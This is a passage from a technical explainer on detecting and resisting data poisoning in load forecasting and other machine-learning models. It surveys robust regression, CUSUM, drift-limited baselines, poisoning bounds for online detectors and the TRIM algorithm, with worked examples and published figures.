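Forecasters have used checks of this kind for years, mainly to clean up bad data. *GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (Xie and Hong, 2016) describes data cleansing as part of the first stage of Xie's entry to the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition. The entry compared each reading with the vanilla model's prediction and treated it as an anomaly if the error was more than 50%.

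That is a very loose limit for catching an attacker. Forecasters usually express the error as a share of the recorded value, so if the prediction were 100 megawatts, the check would flag only readings above 200 or below about 67. It would catch a misplaced decimal point or a dead meter but pass the reading of 109. *Forecasting* reports that later researchers improved the method by deriving the threshold from the data.

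Even with a tighter threshold, a forecasting model still needs to tolerate some bad data. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that anomaly detection can leave some altered readings in place and also raise false alarms. They trained a neural network to forecast the next day's average demand from the previous 168 hourly readings, and found that changes to the most recent readings did much more damage than changes to older ones. This is a reason to check readings promptly, since altered readings can distort the model's forecasts before anyone retrains it.

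Most published experiments measure how inaccurate forecasts become when altered records stay in the training data, rather than how many of those records a check would find. Luo, Hong and Fang (2017), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied randomly chosen readings by random factors and then forecast a year ahead with four standard kinds of model. Support vector regression, which ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance, was the most robust, followed closely by ordinary linear regression. All four failed when the tampering was extensive.

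In a 2022 study, Luo and colleagues altered a random selection of the hourly readings for 2005 and 2006 from the 2012 competition, trained five models on the resulting data, and compared the forecasts for 2007 with clean records. The table gives the average percentage error for three of the models on the combined demand of 20 zones.

| Tampering with the training data | Ordinary regression | Absolute-error regression | Weighted model |
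|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.22% | 5.33% | 5.38% |
| 5% of hours, raised by 200% on average | 9.96% | 5.27% | 5.24% |
| 40% of hours, raised by 50% on average | 17.41% | 5.19% | 5.27% |
| 70% of hours, raised by 50% on average | 32.52% | 20.56% | 9.58% |
| 90% of hours, raised by 50% on average | 41.98% | 39.62% | 32.14% |
| 40% of hours, lowered by 30% | 13.36% | 7.63% | 6.17% |

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so a few huge changes can shift its predictions a lot. Regression on absolute errors behaves more like a median. If five of the town's 50 comparable evenings are 30 megawatts too high, the median barely moves. The median shifts sharply once about half of the comparable readings have moved in the same direction, which fits the jump in the middle column between 40% and 70%.

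The weighted model is the one that Luo and colleagues designed. It first fits a regression on absolute errors, takes the size $\gamma_i$ of each record's error, and gives the record the weight

$$\beta_i=e^{-|\gamma_i-\tilde{\gamma}|/M}$$

Here $\tilde{\gamma}$ is the median error size and $M$ is the median distance of the errors from $\tilde{\gamma}$. A record whose error is $5M$ above the median gets a weight of about 0.7%. This works like a soft threshold, reducing a suspect record's influence without removing the record. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some clean records also get low weights.

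They conclude that their model's error stays below 10% even when 70% of the readings are raised by 50% or lowered by 30% on average. That holds for the combined demand, but not for every zone. In one zone, the reductions raised the error from 9.92% to 18.42%.

Song and Wang tested a different robust regression, which they call SARM, on hourly data from New England. They trained it on 2013 and 2014 and forecast 2015. SARM fits the model repeatedly and, each time, moves suspicious readings towards the current prediction. If a residual $r$ is larger than $\sqrt{\delta}$, SARM replaces the reading with

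$$\hat{y}+\frac{\delta}{r}$$

In their simulations, Song and Wang set $\delta$ to six times the variance of the ordinary noise. For the town, $\delta$ would be 24, so SARM would not change residuals of up to 4.9 megawatts. It would treat the reading of 109 as 102.7, and a reading of 130 as 100.8. Larger residuals therefore have less influence than moderate ones, which may come from clean readings that the model predicted poorly.

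For the electricity test, Song and Wang used a two-stage version of SARM and altered up to 80% of the training hours. They either raised the readings by amounts drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution, or lowered them by uniformly distributed amounts. Without tampering, the average error across ten demand series was about 4.1%, almost the same as for ordinary regression. They report a substantial improvement under tampering, but they show those errors only as curves, and the paper is an unfinished draft with a placeholder for its conclusion.

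Luo and colleagues report firmer figures for the same region and years. When they lowered the values for 70% of the training hours by 30% on average, the error for New England as a whole was 19.06% with ordinary regression and 4.86% with their weighted model.

### Small changes

Both studies made mostly large changes to randomly chosen hours, and a check against a trusted model would find many of them. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 5.22%, as in the first row of the table, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.5%. A limit of three standard deviations would be about 20%. When readings rise by 50% on average, with the spread that Luo and colleagues used, that limit would flag roughly four in five altered readings.

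Luo and colleagues also altered every hour in the training data by smaller amounts. The changes varied from hour to hour, with a standard deviation twice their average. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many hours the same 20% limit would flag.

| Average rise | Forecast error, ordinary regression | Forecast error, weighted model | Estimated share of hours flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
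| 2.5% | 5.09% | 5.07% | 2% |
| 5% | 5.75% | 5.51% | 13% |
| 10% | 8.88% | 8.31% | 40% |
| 15% | 12.80% | 11.31% | 57% |

The weighted model barely helps here because it relies on a majority of untouched records, and there isn't one. A check against trusted history does better because its baseline comes from records the attacker never reached. It also raises flags more often as the damage grows.

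In the first row, tampering slightly reduced the forecast error, from 5.22% to 5.09%. Presumably the clean model's forecasts for 2007 were a little too low, and the altered readings happened to correct them. Good results on trusted test data therefore don't prove that the training data are clean.

Random changes are fairly easy to find because some hours change by much more than the average. Jiao, Tang and colleagues observe in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* that extreme outliers are easy to identify, but that an attacker's more carefully designed changes can escape detection and still seriously affect forecasts. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) developed a different kind of check in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*. According to *Forecasting*, it can find long stretches of abnormal readings that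 conventional methods struggle to detect.

In the town example, a check on single readings quickly loses power. In the next table, the limit is three standard deviations and errors are assumed to be normally distributed.

| Megawatts added to a reading | Flagged, ordinary hour | Flagged, very cold evening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 50% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 31% |
| 14 | almost 100% | 69% |

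Large, sudden changes to a few readings stand out, especially in ordinary hours, but changes within the normal variation usually pass. Scaling by hour and season limits false alarms, but it also lets an attacker make larger changes undetected on cold evenings than at other times. If someone changed the readings for 20 such evenings by 4 megawatts each, the check would have about a 63% chance of flagging none of them, assuming independent errors.

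A small change that affects every hour equally is even harder to notice, particularly if the attacker introduces it gradually. If someone raised a whole year of new readings by 3% in the 20-zone system, where the standard deviation is 6.5%, the check would flag about 51 hours instead of 24. An unusual winter could also produce that excess. If the utility then retrained an ordinary linear regression on that year alone, every forecast would be 3% too high.

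## Slow manipulation and baselines that are updated

Suppose the utility retrains its model every January on the previous year's readings, and someone raises each year's readings to 3% above what the current model expects. No single year looks very strange, but after five years the forecasts are about 16% too high.

The utility could prevent this by never updating its baseline, but the town changes. If demand at a given hour and temperature grows by 2 megawatts, the 6-megawatt threshold will flag about 200 clean readings a year instead of 24. After 4 megawatts of growth, it will flag about 1,400 a year, or nearly four a day, and the engineer will probably stop looking at the alerts. Updating the baseline reduces these false alarms, but the baseline then learns from the same data it is supposed to check.

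### How far a baseline can move

Suppose the utility leaves its reference model alone but adds a correction, $c$, to the predictions. The correction is a moving average of the model's recent residuals. When a reading arrives with residual $r$, the utility updates the correction:

$$c_{\text{new}}=c+w(r-c)$$

The update weight $w$ sets how much a single reading counts. The utility makes the update only if $r$ is within a threshold $T$ of the current correction, and otherwise holds the reading back for investigation. An accepted reading can therefore move the baseline by at most $wT$. With a weight of 0.01 and a threshold of 6 megawatts, the limit is 0.06 megawatts per reading, or 1.44 megawatts a day.

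A smaller weight makes the baseline harder to manipulate but slower to follow real changes:

| Update weight | Most the baseline can move in a day | Time to absorb half of a small real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4 MW | 7 hours |
| 0.01 | 1.44 MW | 3 days |
| 0.001 | 0.14 MW | 29 days |

Lowering the threshold also lowers the cap, but then the utility rejects more clean readings and can't follow a sudden change much larger than the threshold. When the lockdown cut the town's demand by 15 megawatts, almost every genuine reading would have been more than 6 megawatts from the baseline, so the correction would have stayed unchanged until someone reset it by hand.

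The cap limits each step but not the total. With a weight of 0.01, someone who controlled every reading could in principle move the baseline by 10 megawatts in a week, and every reading would pass the check.

The utility can measure this total movement by keeping a frozen older copy of the baseline. If it saved its correction on 1 January, it can subtract that value from today's. With independent errors of 2 megawatts and a weight of 0.01, noise gives the correction a standard deviation of about 0.14 megawatts, so a difference of 1 megawatt is much more than noise would produce. Errors in neighbouring hours tend to be similar, which makes the true standard deviation larger, so the utility should measure it on past years.

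The difference doesn't show whether the town grew or someone tampered with the readings. But an engineer can investigate one large difference, for example by checking the meters against the power stations' output, and nobody could do that for thousands of tiny updates. Comparing with the frozen copy works only if the utility froze it before the tampering began and the attacker can't alter it.

### Limits on an attacker's progress

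Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move a baseline of this kind. They studied a simple detector from computer security that averages past records to find a centre, flags any new record farther from the centre than a fixed radius, and adds each accepted record to the average. They assumed a strong attacker who knows the detector and all its data, and can add records but not change existing ones. They measured the attacker's progress as the distance the centre had moved, in radii.

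A lot depends on whether the detector forgets. If it averages everything it has ever accepted, each new record counts for less than the one before. Moving the centre by $D$ radii then takes at least $n(e^D-1)$ poisoned records, where $n$ is the number of records at the start. If the detector keeps only a fixed window of $n$ records, each new one can move the centre by $1/n$ of the radius, which is again the update weight times the threshold. The attacker then needs only about $nD$ records. With 1,000 records at the start, the difference looks like this:

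| Distance to move the centre | Poisoned records needed, unlimited memory | Poisoned records needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

In 2006, Nelson and Joseph found exponential protection against slow manipulation for a detector with unlimited memory. But a detector that keeps every record adjusts to real change more and more slowly, which defeats the purpose of updating it. Kloft and Laskov considered several rules for choosing which old record to drop, including dropping the one most similar to the new record, but none restored the exponential protection.

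These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If clean records keep arriving, they pull the centre back, and the pull grows as the centre moves away. Suppose the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the records. On average, the poisoned records push the centre by at most $\nu/n$ of a radius per step, and the clean ones pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. These effects balance when

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

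The attacker's share of the records limits how far the centre can move on average, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the records can move it by about 0.05 of a radius, and one who supplies half can move it by a full radius. By the same reasoning, someone who controls a tenth of the town's readings could shift its correction by at most 0.67 megawatts. Someone who can rewrite the central demand file controls all the readings, so the limit doesn't apply.

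The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every clean record. In practice, some clean records end up outside the radius as the centre moves, and once the detector rejects them they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the system returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. The ceiling then becomes

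$$D\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 5% of the records poisoned and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this gives 0.058 of a radius, compared with 0.053 from the simpler formula.

They tested the analysis on 2,950 ordinary web requests, recorded at a German research institute, and on 20 kinds of real attack on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 of a radius outside the boundary, so the centre didn't have to move far. With full control of the traffic, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of a 250-record window. With partial control, the calculated minimum share of traffic the attacker needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In simulation, an attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2% failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

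That is a close match, but the ceiling depends on the average clean record staying at the original centre. If clean traffic drifted, false alarms would rise and could stop the updates just when the detector needed them. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new records for, say, 24 hours and estimating the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from them. This at least gives someone a chance to look at the data first.

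Another approach makes the update itself less sensitive to extreme records. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied detectors for the backbone networks that carry internet traffic over long distances. These detectors use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic, and they raise an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit those patterns. The part that doesn't fit works like a residual.

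Rubinstein and colleagues tried three ways of poisoning the training traffic and found that each could substantially improve an attacker's chance of evading detection later. Related work on the same detectors found that gradual poisoning needed much less added traffic than sudden poisoning and took only moderately longer.

Their repair, ANTIDOTE, replaces ordinary PCA with a more robust way of finding the patterns. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions in which traffic varies most, so a few extreme records can distort it, as they can ordinary regression. ANTIDOTE withstood the poisoning and raised significantly fewer false alarms than poisoned PCA. Its protection presumably weakens when an attacker shifts most of the records slightly, as happened with Luo and colleagues' weighted model.

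### Adding up small errors

A shift too small to show in any single reading can still show in a long run of readings. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the standardised residuals $z_t$ after subtracting a small allowance $k$ from each:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects downward shifts. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from building up, because an average reading in normal conditions subtracts $k$ from the sum, which can't fall below zero.

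With the common settings $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, standardised residuals of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1 bring the sum to 3.0, although each is well below the usual limit of 3. If someone adds 2 megawatts to every reading, the residuals average one standard deviation, so the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading and should reach 5 after about ten readings.

JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a blog post by a statistical software maker, gives the average number of readings before an alarm. The limit on single readings in this comparison is three standard deviations.

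| Shift, in standard deviations | Readings to an alarm, single-reading limit | Readings to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-reading limit, and it raises slightly fewer false alarms. The single-reading limit is faster only for large shifts, so the utility should run both. In the 20-zone system, where a 3% rise was less than half a standard deviation, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about two days on average. The last time the sum was at zero gives a rough date for the start of the shift, so the utility knows how far back to quarantine data.

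The allowance determines which shifts the test detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives half the target shift as the best choice, so $k=0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation. With a smaller allowance, the test detects smaller shifts sooner but large ones later. After an investigation, the utility can restart the sum above zero. According to JMP, this "head start" speeds up detection if the problem remains and has little effect otherwise.

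All these averages assume independent errors. If the model underpredicts throughout a two-day heatwave, it produces 48 positive residuals in a row, and the sum can pass 5 without any tampering. The utility can allow for this by running the test on past years that it trusts and raising $h$ until the number of alarms is tolerable, but a higher $h$ delays the detection of real shifts.

CUSUM also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose readings rise by 0.002 megawatts an hour, or about 17.5 megawatts over a year. A moving correction with a weight of 0.01 follows this rise so closely that the errors average only 0.2 megawatts, or a tenth of a standard deviation. At that shift, JMP gives an average of 349 readings between alarms, not much less than the 465 with no shift. Measured against a frozen copy of the baseline, the same rise reaches one standard deviation after six weeks, and alarms then come about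 every ten readings.

The frozen copy will raise the same alarms if the town is growing. Once the utility has confirmed the growth from another source, it can save a new copy and keep the old ones.

### Forecasts that adapt to the anomaly

A model can have a moving baseline even if nobody retrains it. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tests TimesFM, without further training, on records from a water treatment plant. TimesFM is a forecasting model trained on a large collection of data series from many fields. The records cover 51 sensor and control channels over 11 days, seven of normal operation and four that include anomalies.

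For each channel, TimesFM read the latest 100 values and predicted the next 32. Uray and colleagues added up the errors across the channels and looked for times when the total was high. The error rose sharply when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between.

TimesFM's baseline moves with every reading, even though its learned parameters do not change, because it predicts from a sliding window of 100 readings. At the start of an anomaly, the window still holds normal readings, so the forecast is wrong. Once the anomaly has filled the window, the model forecasts more of the same and is accurate. When the readings return to normal, the error rises again until normal readings have refilled the window.

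Methods with a fixed baseline for normal behaviour did much better on the same plant. The comparison used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of anomalies found. A PCA model fitted once to the week of normal data scored 0.833. Uray and colleagues also fed TimesFM's internal representations of the data to a separate anomaly detector, which scored 0.480.

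The study reports a score near zero for the prediction errors, which is hard to reconcile with choosing the threshold to maximise the score, as it says was done. A threshold low enough to flag every reading should do about as well as random guessing, which scored 0.218. The rise and fall of the error is therefore better evidence than the score. The study covers only one forecasting model and one plant, and it concerns anomalies in operating data, so it bears on poisoned training data only by analogy.

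The analogy is fairly direct for electricity forecasts, though. Some models, including the neural network that Tang and colleagues tested, predict demand from the previous week of readings. If someone raises all the readings by the same amount, such a model will probably show large errors at first and small ones once the altered readings fill its inputs. The vanilla model predicts from the calendar and the temperature, so its errors would persist. A utility that uses recent readings to improve its forecasts should also keep a model that doesn't use them, to check the data.

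Uray and colleagues suggest using models like TimesFM to detect when a series changes. The utility would then treat a sharp rise in error as the start of a period to investigate, and would not treat the later fall in error as a reason to end the investigation.

### Comparing versions of a model

The utility can also compare the current model's predictions with those of an old version, as Bursztein recommends for spam filters. If last January's model predicts 100 megawatts for this evening and the current one predicts 106, data added since January has changed the prediction. This comparison doesn't need the recorded value for this evening, which may be false.

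Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, used this idea to check incoming training data. They studied an attack on models that learn from a continuous stream, in which many slightly altered batches do little visible damage but leave the model fragile, and a final batch then causes a sudden drop in accuracy. The attacker adapts the data to the model's current state, so an older version may respond to the same data differently.

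They call their measure Memorization Discrepancy. For an incoming record $x$, it is

$$\mathbb{D}\big(f(x;\theta^{t-k}),\ f(x;\theta^{t})\big)$$

where $\theta^t$ stands for the current model, $\theta^{t-k}$ for the version $k$ rounds of training earlier, and $f$ for the probabilities that a model gives to each possible label. In most of the experiments, $\mathbb{D}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical.

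Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean data for 40 passes and then fed it poisoned batches of 100 images. Comparing the current model with a version from four passes earlier gave an average discrepancy of 0.43 on clean images and 0.73 on poisoned ones. With a version from 20 passes earlier, the figures were 0.47 and 1.58. An older version usually separated the two kinds of image better, though not always. With another type of network, poisoned images scored lower than clean ones at an interval of four passes, and clearly higher only from 28 passes onwards. Zhu and colleagues found no general rule for choosing the interval.

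One defence compares the current model with a single, fixed earlier version. If an image's discrepancy is above a threshold, the defence makes small changes to the image so that the model predicts its label better, until the discrepancy is low enough. The threshold rises with each batch because learning from clean data also moves the model away from its earlier version.

The table compares this with ordinary training and two existing defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One defence limits how much a batch can change the model, and the other corrects every image. Accuracy was 86.3% before the stream began.

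| Method | Final accuracy, poisoned stream | Final accuracy, clean stream |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.4% | 84.4% |
| Limiting each batch's effect | 75.1% | 86.2% |
| Correcting every image | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Correcting images with high discrepancy | 77.3% | 84.7% |

The new method did best on the poisoned stream and avoided most of the damage that correcting every image does to clean data. But it beat the simpler defence of limiting each batch's effect by only about two points on the poisoned stream, and it did worse than that defence on the clean stream. On poisoned data from two other image sets, it beat the simpler defence by 0.5 and 1.6 points.

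The condition for correcting an image would make a poor alarm, because it was met 28% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 data. These false positives do little harm when the response is a small correction, but there would be too many for an engineer to investigate each one. Raising the threshold reduces corrections but lets more poison through. In a small test of three thresholds, the share of examples that got past the defence rose from 12.5% at the lowest threshold to 87.5% at the highest.

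The threshold also has to match the old version. With a version from pass 30 and a threshold meant for pass 20, final accuracy on the poisoned stream fell to 63.6%. Recalibrating the threshold brought it back to 76.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the measure and tries to keep the discrepancy low. On an undefended model, the accuracy lost to the final batch fell from 30 points to about 5 as they made the attacker's constraint stricter, so the attacker had to give up most of the immediate effect to avoid this check. However, the earlier version of the model in these experiments always came from before the attack, and a defender facing a slow attack may not know which of its old versions are clean.

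FLDetector applies a similar comparison to federated learning, the shared training in the earlier hospital example. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), FLDetector predicts each participant's model from past models and flags participants whose actual models repeatedly differ a lot from the predictions. Requiring several rounds of disagreement should reduce false alarms from a single odd update.

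Results have been mixed. In tests reported in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), FLDetector often failed to identify malicious participants accurately. The paper attributes the failures of such defences to differences between the participants' data, which make honest updates hard to tell from malicious ones. It also proposes a rival method, FLForensics, so its comparison is not independent. FLForensics looks for malicious participants after an attack has succeeded, and its detection accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in every experiment.

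A participant's own history is also a doubtful baseline if they were malicious from the start. Someone who follows the normal training procedure on consistently poisoned data might send updates as predictable as anyone else's.

### How early an attack began and how long it lasted

A clean baseline has to come from before the attack began. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes describing attacks by their timing instead of by the number of poisoned records. Assuming a limit on that number is hard to justify when an attacker can post as much as they like online or pose as many users.

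They define two measures. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted:

$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{first}}+1$$

$$\text{duration}=t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}+1$$

Here $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the earliest and latest records that the attacker added or removed, and the added 1 counts the first period. If someone poisons readings from March to May and the utility stops collecting in December, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three months.

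The measures depend on dates that the attacker can't set directly. An attacker can choose when to submit a record, or block a genuine one and resubmit it later, but can't backdate it. A hacked meter can report any date, so the utility should use the date it received each reading. It also has to stop people from rewriting old entries, which is another use for the append-only ledger.

Wang and Feizi use the dates in a defence based on voting. The defender trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the latest 24 models vote on every prediction. An attack that began at most $\tau$ months ago can have affected only the last $\tau$ models. When all 24 agree, an attack that began within the last 11 months can't have changed the result, however many records it poisoned, because at least 13 of the votes come from models trained before it started. If four of the oldest models disagree with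 the rest, the guarantee falls to seven months.

They tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The models had to assign each headline to one of 41 sections of the site. For a sizeable share of the test headlines, the vote was provably safe from attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The best single model was only about 54% accurate, and voting lowered accuracy slightly. The guarantee is only that an attack can't change the vote, which may be wrong even without an attack.

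The headlines also show that the right update rate depends on the subject. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest 12 months instead of just the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 52% to 62% on travel. World news changes quickly, so old headlines make predictions worse, while for travel, having more examples matters more than having recent ones. A utility might similarly update its correction for working hours more often than its correction for quiet summer nights.

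Training each voting model on several months of data weakens the protection against short attacks, because each poisoned month then affects several models. Adding more models strengthens the protection but slightly reduces accuracy. But someone who has been altering records slowly for two years will have affected all 24 monthly models, so the vote no longer guarantees any protection.

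## Finding poisoned records when the history is itself suspect

A model fitted to poisoned records learns partly from the attacker's data, so its largest errors can fall on clean records. Suppose a dataset has five clean points, (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,5), which lie exactly on the line $y=x$, and a poisoned sixth point at (20,0).

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest total squared error. The clean points rise with a slope of 1, but the fitted line has a slope of −0.13.

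| Record | Prediction | Residual | Leverage | Error in a fit without the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 3.13 | −2.13 | 0.26 | −2.87 |
| (2,2) | 3.00 | −1.00 | 0.23 | −1.29 |
| (3,3) | 2.87 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| (4,4) | 2.74 | 1.26 | 0.18 | 1.54 |
| (5,5) | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.17 | 2.88 |
| (20,0) | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.97 | −20.00 |

The poisoned point misses the line by only 0.66, while the clean points at either end miss it by more than 2. An analyst who deleted the record with the largest residual would delete (5,5), and the refitted line would still slope downwards.

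### Leverage and masking

The fourth column explains the small residual. Leverage measures how strongly a record's position among the inputs lets it pull the fitted model towards itself. For a straight line fitted by least squares, it is

$$h_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average input, here 5.83. The poisoned point is so far from that average that its leverage is 0.97. If someone raised its $y$ value by 1, the line at $x=20$ would rise by 0.97, so the line ends up close to the point wherever the attacker puts it.

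Dividing a record's residual by $1-h_i$ gives the error it would have if the model were fitted without it. For the poisoned point, this is −0.66/0.033, or −20, because the five clean points predict 20 at $x=20$ and the recorded value is 0. Most other kinds of model have no exact shortcut like this, so the defender has to retrain without the record or estimate the effect of removing it.

A record can have high leverage without having been tampered with. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, distinguish good leverage points from bad ones. Both have unusual inputs, but only the good ones follow the same pattern as the other records. The town's coldest evening has high leverage, but it is also one of the few records the model can use to learn how demand behaves in extreme cold.

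Dividing by $1-h_i$ works because there is only one poisoned point. If the attacker adds a second record at (20,0), the line is still pulled down when either one is removed. The corrected error of each is then −0.66, while those of (1,1) and (5,5) are about 2.9 in size. Statisticians use the term masking when poisoned records distort the fitted model so much that their own errors, or one another's, look small.

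Masking also happens in ordinary industrial data. Hubert and colleagues describe 677 metal parts for television sets, each with nine measurements, from a new Philips production line. A standard measure of distance from the average part showed only a few isolated outliers. A robust version of it, which a minority of bad records can't distort, revealed a group of abnormal parts between the 491st and the 565th. These parts had shifted the average and widened the apparent spread, so they looked normal by the standard measure.

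Regression on absolute errors, which handled altered demand readings well in Luo and colleagues' experiments, does not solve the problem. On the six points, it fits a line through (20,0) and (3,3), so the poisoned record has a residual of zero. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, explains that the method protects against extreme outputs but not extreme inputs. A utility that uses it to guard against false demand readings is still exposed to false temperature readings.

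### Trimmed fits

Rousseeuw's remedy is to fit the model to the majority of the records and ignore the rest. Least trimmed squares ranks the squared residuals from smallest to largest and minimises the sum of the smallest $h$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{h} (r^2)_{i:n}$$

$\theta$ is the model's coefficients, $n$ is the number of records and $(r^2)_{i:n}$ is the $i$-th smallest squared residual. Each candidate line has its own ranking of residuals, so the method chooses the line and the records to leave out at the same time.

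The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad records that can push a fitted model arbitrarily far from the right answer. For ordinary least squares, a single record is enough. Least trimmed squares with $h$ just over half of the records has a breakdown point of almost 50%, which is the best any method can do, because beyond that the bad records could be the majority. Hubert and colleagues usually keep about 75% of the records, which lowers the breakdown point to 25% but makes the estimates more precise when there is little contamination.

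In the same 1984 paper, Rousseeuw tested a closely related method, which minimises the median squared residual. He generated 30 good points around the line $y=x+2$ and added a cluster of 20 bad ones around (7,2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and its largest residuals belonged to good points. The median method gave a slope of 0.97.

His harder test used real measurements of 20 wood samples, four of which he replaced with bad values that were not extreme on any single measurement. Only one least squares residual stood out, and Rousseeuw calls it a false trail. The residuals from the median fit made all four bad records easy to spot.

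Rousseeuw recommends running both an ordinary and a robust fit. If they agree closely, the analyst can trust the ordinary one. If they don't, the residuals from the robust fit show which records are responsible. This helps a utility that doubts its history, because the comparison works without trusted data as long as most records are clean.

### TRIM

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted trimming to defend regression models against deliberate poisoning. Their method, TRIM, starts with $N$ records and an estimate that $p$ of them are poisoned:

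1. Choose $N-p$ records at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Use the fitted model to predict all $N$ records, and keep the $N-p$ with the smallest errors.
4. Refit the model to the records just kept.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops changing.

Neither repeated step can increase the loss, because step 3 picks the records that best fit the current model and step 4 picks the model that best fits those records. There are finitely many ways to choose $N-p$ records, so the procedure must stop. In the experiments, it stopped within a few dozen rounds.

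It can stop in the wrong place, though. With the six points and an estimate of one poisoned record, TRIM keeps five points and has six possible starts:

| Point left out at the start | Point left out at the end | Final slope | Final mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20,0) | (20,0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (1,1) or (2,2) | (1,1) | −0.18 | 1.44 |
| (3,3), (4,4) or (5,5) | (5,5) | −0.12 | 1.28 |

Only the start that omits the poisoned point recovers the true line. In the other five starts, the poisoned point pulls the first fit towards itself, and TRIM then discards a clean point at one end. The defender therefore needs to run TRIM from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest final loss, which in this example is the correct one.

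The choice of starting records also matters. Hubert and colleagues describe a fast algorithm for least trimmed squares that starts with the fewest records that can determine the model, which for a line is two. It then keeps the $h$ records closest to that line and continues as TRIM does. Of the 15 pairs among the six points, ten contain no poison and all ten lead to the right answer, so two thirds of the starts succeed, compared with one sixth when TRIM starts with five points.

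This advantage fades as models grow. The vanilla load forecasting model has 289 inputs, so a minimal start needs about 289 records. If 1% of the history is poisoned, only about one random start in 20 will be clean. If 5% is poisoned, only about one in three million will be. A start that includes poisoned records can still lead to a good result, but the defender can no longer count on drawing a clean one.

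### What TRIM guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that poisoned records can do. Suppose there are $n$ clean records and $p$ poisoned ones, with $\alpha=p/n$ less than 1. Let $\hat\theta$ be the best possible trimmed fit and $\theta^*$ the model that the clean records alone would have produced. Then there is a set $D'$ of at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean records for which

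$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,L(D_{\text{clean}},\theta^*)$$

MSE is the mean squared error and $L$ is the training loss, which are the same for ordinary least squares. With one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the right-hand side is 1.25 times the clean model's loss.

The trimmed fit could keep exactly the clean records and use $\theta^*$, so the best trimmed fit has a total loss no larger than that of $\theta^*$ on the clean records. At most $p$ of the $n$ records it keeps are poisoned, so at least $n-p$ are clean. The total squared error on these clean records can't exceed the clean model's total loss, and dividing by $n-p$ instead of $n$ gives the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$. The argument makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the poisoned records.

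The bound applies to the best possible trimmed fit (the global optimum), which TRIM may not find. In the six-point example, the clean loss is zero, so the bound requires the model to fit at least four clean points perfectly. The five starts that got stuck all produced fits that violate the bound.

The bound also leaves out some of the clean records. If 876 poisoned records are added to a year of 8,760 clean hourly records, the guarantee covers at least 7,884 of the clean ones. The model could be badly wrong on the other 876, which could include every very cold evening.

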